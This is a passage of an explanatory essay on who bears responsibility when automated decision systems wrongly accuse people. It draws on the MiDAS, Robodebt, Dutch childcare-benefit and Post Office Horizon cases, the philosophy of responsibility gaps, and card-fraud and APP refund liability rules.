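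Claimants sued in 2015, and in July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that they could seek damages. According to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022), this was the first time the court had held that people could collect damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. People can collect these damages if state law offers no other adequate remedy. The state agreed to pay $20 million later that year, nine years after the first accusations.

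Putting people back in charge did not solve everything. During the pandemic the agency opened more than two million fraud investigations. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that about 800,000 were still open in December 2022, and that the agency had paid nothing on nearly 80% of those. Some of these claims were probably fraudulent, but an honest claimant who waits a year for a decision may suffer as much as one who gets a wrong decision immediately.

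### Australia and the Netherlands

Australia's Robodebt scheme also used a fixed rule. It compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records and often assumed they had earned the annual amount evenly through the year.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second, when she claimed benefits. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$200. Because she earned nothing while claiming, she was entitled to the full amount. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, which would cut the benefit by A$400. Over 13 fortnights, the scheme would calculate a debt of A$5,200, although she owed nothing.

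Recipients had to disprove such debts, often with payslips several years old, and some succeeded. From 2017 a tribunal found in individual cases that averaging couldn't establish a debt, but the department neither appealed nor stopped using the method. The scheme affected more than 440,000 people, according to The Independent. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) reports that a government inquiry concluded the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income.

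In 2020 the government agreed to repay A$751 million with A$112 million in interest. According to The Conversation, the inquiry then led to further claims, which the government settled for another A$475 million in September 2025. SBS reports that some claimants still want the people who ran the scheme to be held accountable.

In the Dutch childcare-benefits affair, the tax authority used a learned model from 2013 to score applications by risk, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that they weren't told why a score was high, so they had little basis for disagreeing with it.

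The model was only part of the problem. Investigators also treated every parent who used a suspect childcare agency as a possible fraudster. Under the authority's strict reading of the law, a parent who couldn't document a small part of their costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. The affair harmed more than 30,000 parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

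### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office used accounting software called Horizon, which contained no learned model. Faults in the software made money seem to be missing from branches, and the Post Office prosecuted the subpostmasters who ran them. Mayer Brown (2025) puts the number of convictions between 1999 and 2015 at more than 900, or over 50 a year. Before Horizon, the average was six a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage*.

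A change in the law had made these prosecutions easier. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer's records in a criminal case in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. Courts now presume that it was. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution must then prove it worked. The Post Office had supported the change and called the old requirement "somewhat onerous".

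In practice a subpostmaster could hardly ever rebut it. She could see the shortfall on her own screen but not the code or the records of faults in other branches. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that subpostmasters lacked both the computing knowledge and the forensic accounting skills to find the error.

In a statement quoted by BCS, the professional body for computing, the ministry blamed the convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. A new presumption wouldn't stop prosecutors from being dishonest, but a prosecutor who has to prove that a system works must at least look for its faults. Successive governments have also objected that proving every system reliable would slow the courts, because almost all criminal cases use some computer evidence.

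In a consultation that closed in April 2025, the ministry suggested a narrower reform covering evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detector, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. In February 2026 the law reform charity JUSTICE supported an amendment that would have set new conditions for admitting computer evidence. A debate the following month, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), turned instead to changing the procedural rules for criminal cases. One member of the House of Lords complained that this would leave the presumption in place. The bill has since become law, and the presumption appears to remain.

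Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions in May 2024. By 30 September 2026 the redress schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

| Case | Kind of system | What the accused had to do | Period of the wrongful claims | Broad correction |
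|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Fixed rules | Answer a questionnaire within ten days, or appeal | 2013–2015 | 2016–2017 |
| Robodebt | Fixed rule of averaging | Find old payslips | 2016–2019 | 2020 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Learned model for selecting cases, with officials deciding | Document every cost | 2005–2019 | From 2020 |
| Post Office | Ordinary accounting software | Show that the software was faulty | 1999–2015 | 2024 |

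In all four cases, an institution treated a suspicious record as proof and left the accused to disprove it. Appeals dealt with one person at a time, while the same mistake led to new accusations. These failures did not require advanced AI. An expert could have read the rules of MiDAS or Robodebt in an afternoon, so making models easier to read would not have prevented either failure.

### Can a learning machine leave nobody responsible?

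In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could control it and roughly predict its behavior. But a machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could foresee. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

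MiDAS doesn't fit this description. Its rules were fixed, and anyone who read them could foresee that people who had stopped checking an old account would miss the deadline.

A false decline fits better, since no engineer can say in advance whether a model with billions of parameters will refuse a particular customer. But the company can predict how many false declines there will be. If tests show that the model wrongly refuses one honest payment in a thousand, the company knows to expect about a thousand false declines in a million honest payments. It chooses to cause them when it switches the model on, even though it doesn't know which customers will be affected.

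In 2015 the philosopher Deborah Johnson responded to arguments like Matthias's by saying that a responsibility gap isn't inevitable. She argued that whether anyone is responsible depends on the arrangements people make when they design and adopt a technology, and that they can refuse to release a machine if nobody will take responsibility for it. One simple arrangement is to make whoever chooses to use a system responsible for its mistakes. A customer refused by her bank would complain to the bank, which could recover its costs from the company that supplied the model. Michigan's agency would be responsible for MiDAS's mistakes, whatever its contractors had done.

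This reply is more convincing about who should pay than about who is to blame. Suppose a bank tests a model carefully, and the model then reacts unexpectedly to a new kind of shop. The engineers may not deserve blame, which supports Matthias's argument. The bank can still owe the customer an explanation and compensation, because it chose the risk and earns the profit.

### Blaming the nearest person

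In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger, which she called the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the machine's reputation. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected in a confusing situation, the pilots had little practice at flying by hand at that height, and much of the public discussion centred on their mistakes.

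The subpostmasters are an even clearer example, because they were the people closest to Horizon and the Post Office blamed them for the system's errors. With MiDAS, the blame fell on the claimants, who didn't operate the system. Elish's idea therefore needs to be somewhat broader, because an institution can also protect its machine by blaming the person it has harmed.

When an AI system declines a legitimate transaction and a fraud reviewer upholds the refusal, her name is on the decision and she may be blamed for it. If she had only one minute to review the case, a company that disciplines her and keeps that limit will get the same mistake from her successor.

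### Conditions for meaningful human control

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control of a machine. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons that matter to the people who design and use it. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what the system can do and accept that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision, so a payment model can in principle meet both.

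MiDAS failed the tracking condition because it responded to a missed deadline, not to whether the person had lied. Whether it met the tracing condition is harder to judge from the outside. Officials chose the rules, but it isn't clear that anyone who understood them also accepted responsibility for the results.

A fraud model tracks the risk of theft reasonably well. Whether it tracks harm to honest customers depends on the costs the company gives it. The flat $10 assumed earlier treats every refusal as equally harmful. The tracing condition requires someone who knows how often the model refuses honest people and has the authority to change the threshold, but that person doesn't have to understand the model's parameters.

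The conditions help designers build a system, but they don't determine who should pay when it fails. Even a well-controlled system makes mistakes, and the people who lose money as a result still need to be compensated.

### Paying without explaining the model

Card law solves much of this problem without requiring anyone to explain how a model works. If a thief uses a customer's card in the EU, her bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day. She may have to bear up to €50 of the losses from before she reported the card missing, and more if she was grossly negligent or acted fraudulently. US law limits a credit-card holder's loss to $50. For debit cards, the limit starts at $50 but rises if the customer is slow to report the problem.

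EU law also takes the opposite approach to the British presumption about computers. If a customer denies making a payment, the bank's record that someone used her card isn't necessarily enough to prove that she authorised it. The bank must provide evidence of fraud or gross negligence by the customer. With the same protection, a subpostmaster could have made the Post Office prove that the missing money had existed.

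Once the customer has her refund, card-network rules decide which company bears the loss. For an online payment it is often the merchant, or the cardholder's bank if the customer passed an identity check. These rules can also change behaviour. In October 2015 US card networks moved the cost of counterfeit-card fraud to whichever company had not adopted chip technology. Visa reported that by March 2019 this kind of fraud had fallen by 87% at merchants with chip readers. Total losses fell by much less because criminals partly moved to online fraud.

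### Refunds for people tricked into paying

The United Kingdom has extended this approach to authorised fraud, in which a criminal persuades the customer to make the transfer herself. Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to refund most victims when the payment is between UK accounts. The sending bank pays the refund, normally within five business days, and recovers half from the bank that received the money. The limit is £85,000 per claim, and the sending bank may deduct up to £100 unless the customer is vulnerable. It can refuse a refund if the customer took part in the fraud, or if she ignored warnings through gross negligence and was not vulnerable.

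Splitting the cost gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that collect stolen money. It also spares the victim from proving which bank's model failed.

The UK's Payment Systems Regulator reported that in the first three months of the rule, firms returned 86% of the money lost in claims it covered. In 2023, under mostly voluntary arrangements, victims got back 67%. The two figures cover different sets of claims, so the improvement may be larger or smaller than the difference between them.

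Whether the rule reduces fraud is less clear. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported that losses to authorised fraud rose by 12% in the first half of 2025 from a year earlier, while the number of cases fell by 8%. Nobody knows what would have happened without the rule. Banks also can't control where many of the frauds begin. Mondaq's *Fraud In The Digital Age* cites a UK Finance figure that 78% of authorised fraud originates online. It also describes a government-commissioned review from July 2026, which noted that online platforms have no direct liability to victims and recommended making it an offence for them to fail to prevent fraud.

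### When the maker accepts liability for a diagnosis

Digital Diagnostics, the company behind the first autonomous system for diabetic eye disease, has said that it accepts liability for the system's diagnoses when clinics use it as intended, and that it carries medical malpractice insurance. Since 2019 the American Medical Association has held that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnosis, because they are in the best position to manage the risk.

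A maker can insure against errors it cannot explain, as long as it knows how often they happen. In the earlier example, the system missed 13 cases of eye disease in every 1,000 patients. Suppose one missed case in 100 leads to a successful claim of $200,000. The expected cost is 0.13 × $200,000, or $26,000 per 1,000 patients. The maker could cover it by adding $26 to the price of each examination, and would save money by making the system more accurate.

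Even with such a promise, the clinic remains responsible if it takes poor photographs or fails to pass on a referral. To get compensation, a patient has to discover that the system missed her disease, which may take years, and show that earlier treatment would have saved her sight. The promise doesn't help much with systems that only advise, because the doctor who makes the final decision usually remains liable.

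A new EU directive on defective products will help some patients. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. A court can presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. The maker can then try to rebut the presumption. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial harm, so it would not help someone whose bank wrongly refused her payment.

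### Who pays for a wrongful refusal

Under these rules, firms pay for much of the fraud they miss but seldom for the honest payments they refuse. By the earlier formula, a company blocks a payment when the probability of fraud exceeds C / (C + L), which predicts that a bank would block payments at a lower probability of fraud than if it also had to pay for refusing honest ones.

Suppose a bank must decide whether to allow a £1,000 transfer. Wrongly refusing it would cost the bank £10 in lost business and the customer £40 in inconvenience. Missing a fraud would cost the bank £50 in administration, and somebody would also lose the £1,000.

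| Whose losses count | Cost of a wrongful refusal | Cost of a missed fraud | The bank blocks above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sending bank's, with no refunds | £10 | £50 | 16.7% |
| The sending bank's, if it pays half of each refund | £10 | £550 | 1.8% |
| The sending bank's, if it also compensates customers for wrongful refusals | £50 | £550 | 8.3% |
| Everyone's | £50 | £1,050 | 4.5% |

If the bank doesn't refund fraud losses, it lets through too much fraud because its customers bear the loss, but if it does, it blocks too many honest transfers. Paying compensation for wrongful refusals corrects this, though in the example it makes the bank slightly too lenient because the receiving bank bears half of each refund.

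This prediction is based on invented costs. There seems to be no published study showing that British banks lowered their thresholds after October 2024, and banks don't routinely publish how many honest payments they stop. Researchers could test the prediction if they had the banks' own records. If liability drives a bank's decisions, its willingness to block payments should rise with their size up to £85,000 and then level off, because the refund it owes doesn't grow beyond that amount.

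Some rules already make banks pay for stopping legitimate payments. Since October 2024, a British bank that reasonably suspects fraud has been able to delay a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before while it investigates, but it must cover any interest or late fees the delay causes the customer. In the United States, a bank that wrongly refuses to honour a cheque has long been liable for the damage to the customer, which can include harm from being arrested over the unpaid cheque. In some countries, a customer whose account is frozen can also complain to an ombudsman and may receive compensation for distress.

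A fixed payment for every false decline would be harder to design, because fraudsters could attempt suspicious purchases with their own cards to collect it, and the bank would often struggle to tell them from honest customers. Compensation for documented costs, such as a late fee on the rent, is harder to exploit. For small refusals, a regulator could instead charge the bank for the total of its false declines, estimated from a random sample of blocked payments that the bank released.

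### What accountability would require

Each system needs a named owner with the authority to change its threshold and switch it off. British banking rules already require banks to assign responsibilities to individual senior managers. But a manager without the staff or budget to fix the system would become another moral crumple zone. Someone must also be able to investigate the people involved after a failure. *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers* (Rose, 2026) reports that in October 2026, more than two years after Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions, an advisory board warned that legal regulators might lack the powers to investigate the lawyers involved.

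The owner needs a log that an investigator can use to reconstruct a decision. It should record the facts the system used, the version of the model, the score, the threshold and anything a reviewer did. If each record took two kilobytes, logging Visa's 300 billion yearly transactions would take about 600 terabytes, a modest amount for a company of that size. The affected person or her expert must also be able to get the relevant part of the log. Fujitsu kept a record of known errors in Horizon, but the Post Office resisted handing it over when subpostmasters sued.

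An appeal has to reach someone who can reverse the decision before the harm becomes permanent. For a frozen account, that means within a day or two, because people need money for rent and food. The reviewer should be able to release enough for basic needs while she investigates. When a state agency demands money, it should have to prove the debt and should not collect it until the appeal is over. Michigan did the reverse when it treated people who didn't respond as guilty.

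When an appeal reveals a fault, the institution has to look for everyone else the fault affected. If 20,000 people are wrongly accused and one in 20 wins an appeal, 19,000 remain accused. Even a few appeals can be enough to detect a problem. If 23 of the first 25 succeed, the true success rate for similar appeals is very probably above 70%. That is reason enough to suspend the system and find out how many of the people who didn't appeal are innocent, which can't be inferred from the appeals alone.

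Institutions tend to define the affected group too narrowly. The UK's benefits department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with support from the Post Office. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) describes complaints that the department's review of those cases was still moving slowly in July 2026. Before Horizon, the Post Office had also used a faulty system called Capture in some branches. Capture's victims had to wait for a separate compensation scheme, and in March 2026 the Post Office was opposing the first appeal against a Capture-related conviction.

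Finally, the institution should publish how often the system is wrong in each direction, along with the number of appeals, how many succeed and how long they take. A count of the fraud it has stopped leaves out the honest people it has accused. Michigan could have estimated its system's error rate early. If staff had checked 200 of the computer's accusations, chosen at random, and found 186 of them wrong, they would have put the error rate at 93%, give or take about 3.5 percentage points. At two hours per case, ten people could have checked all 200 in a week.
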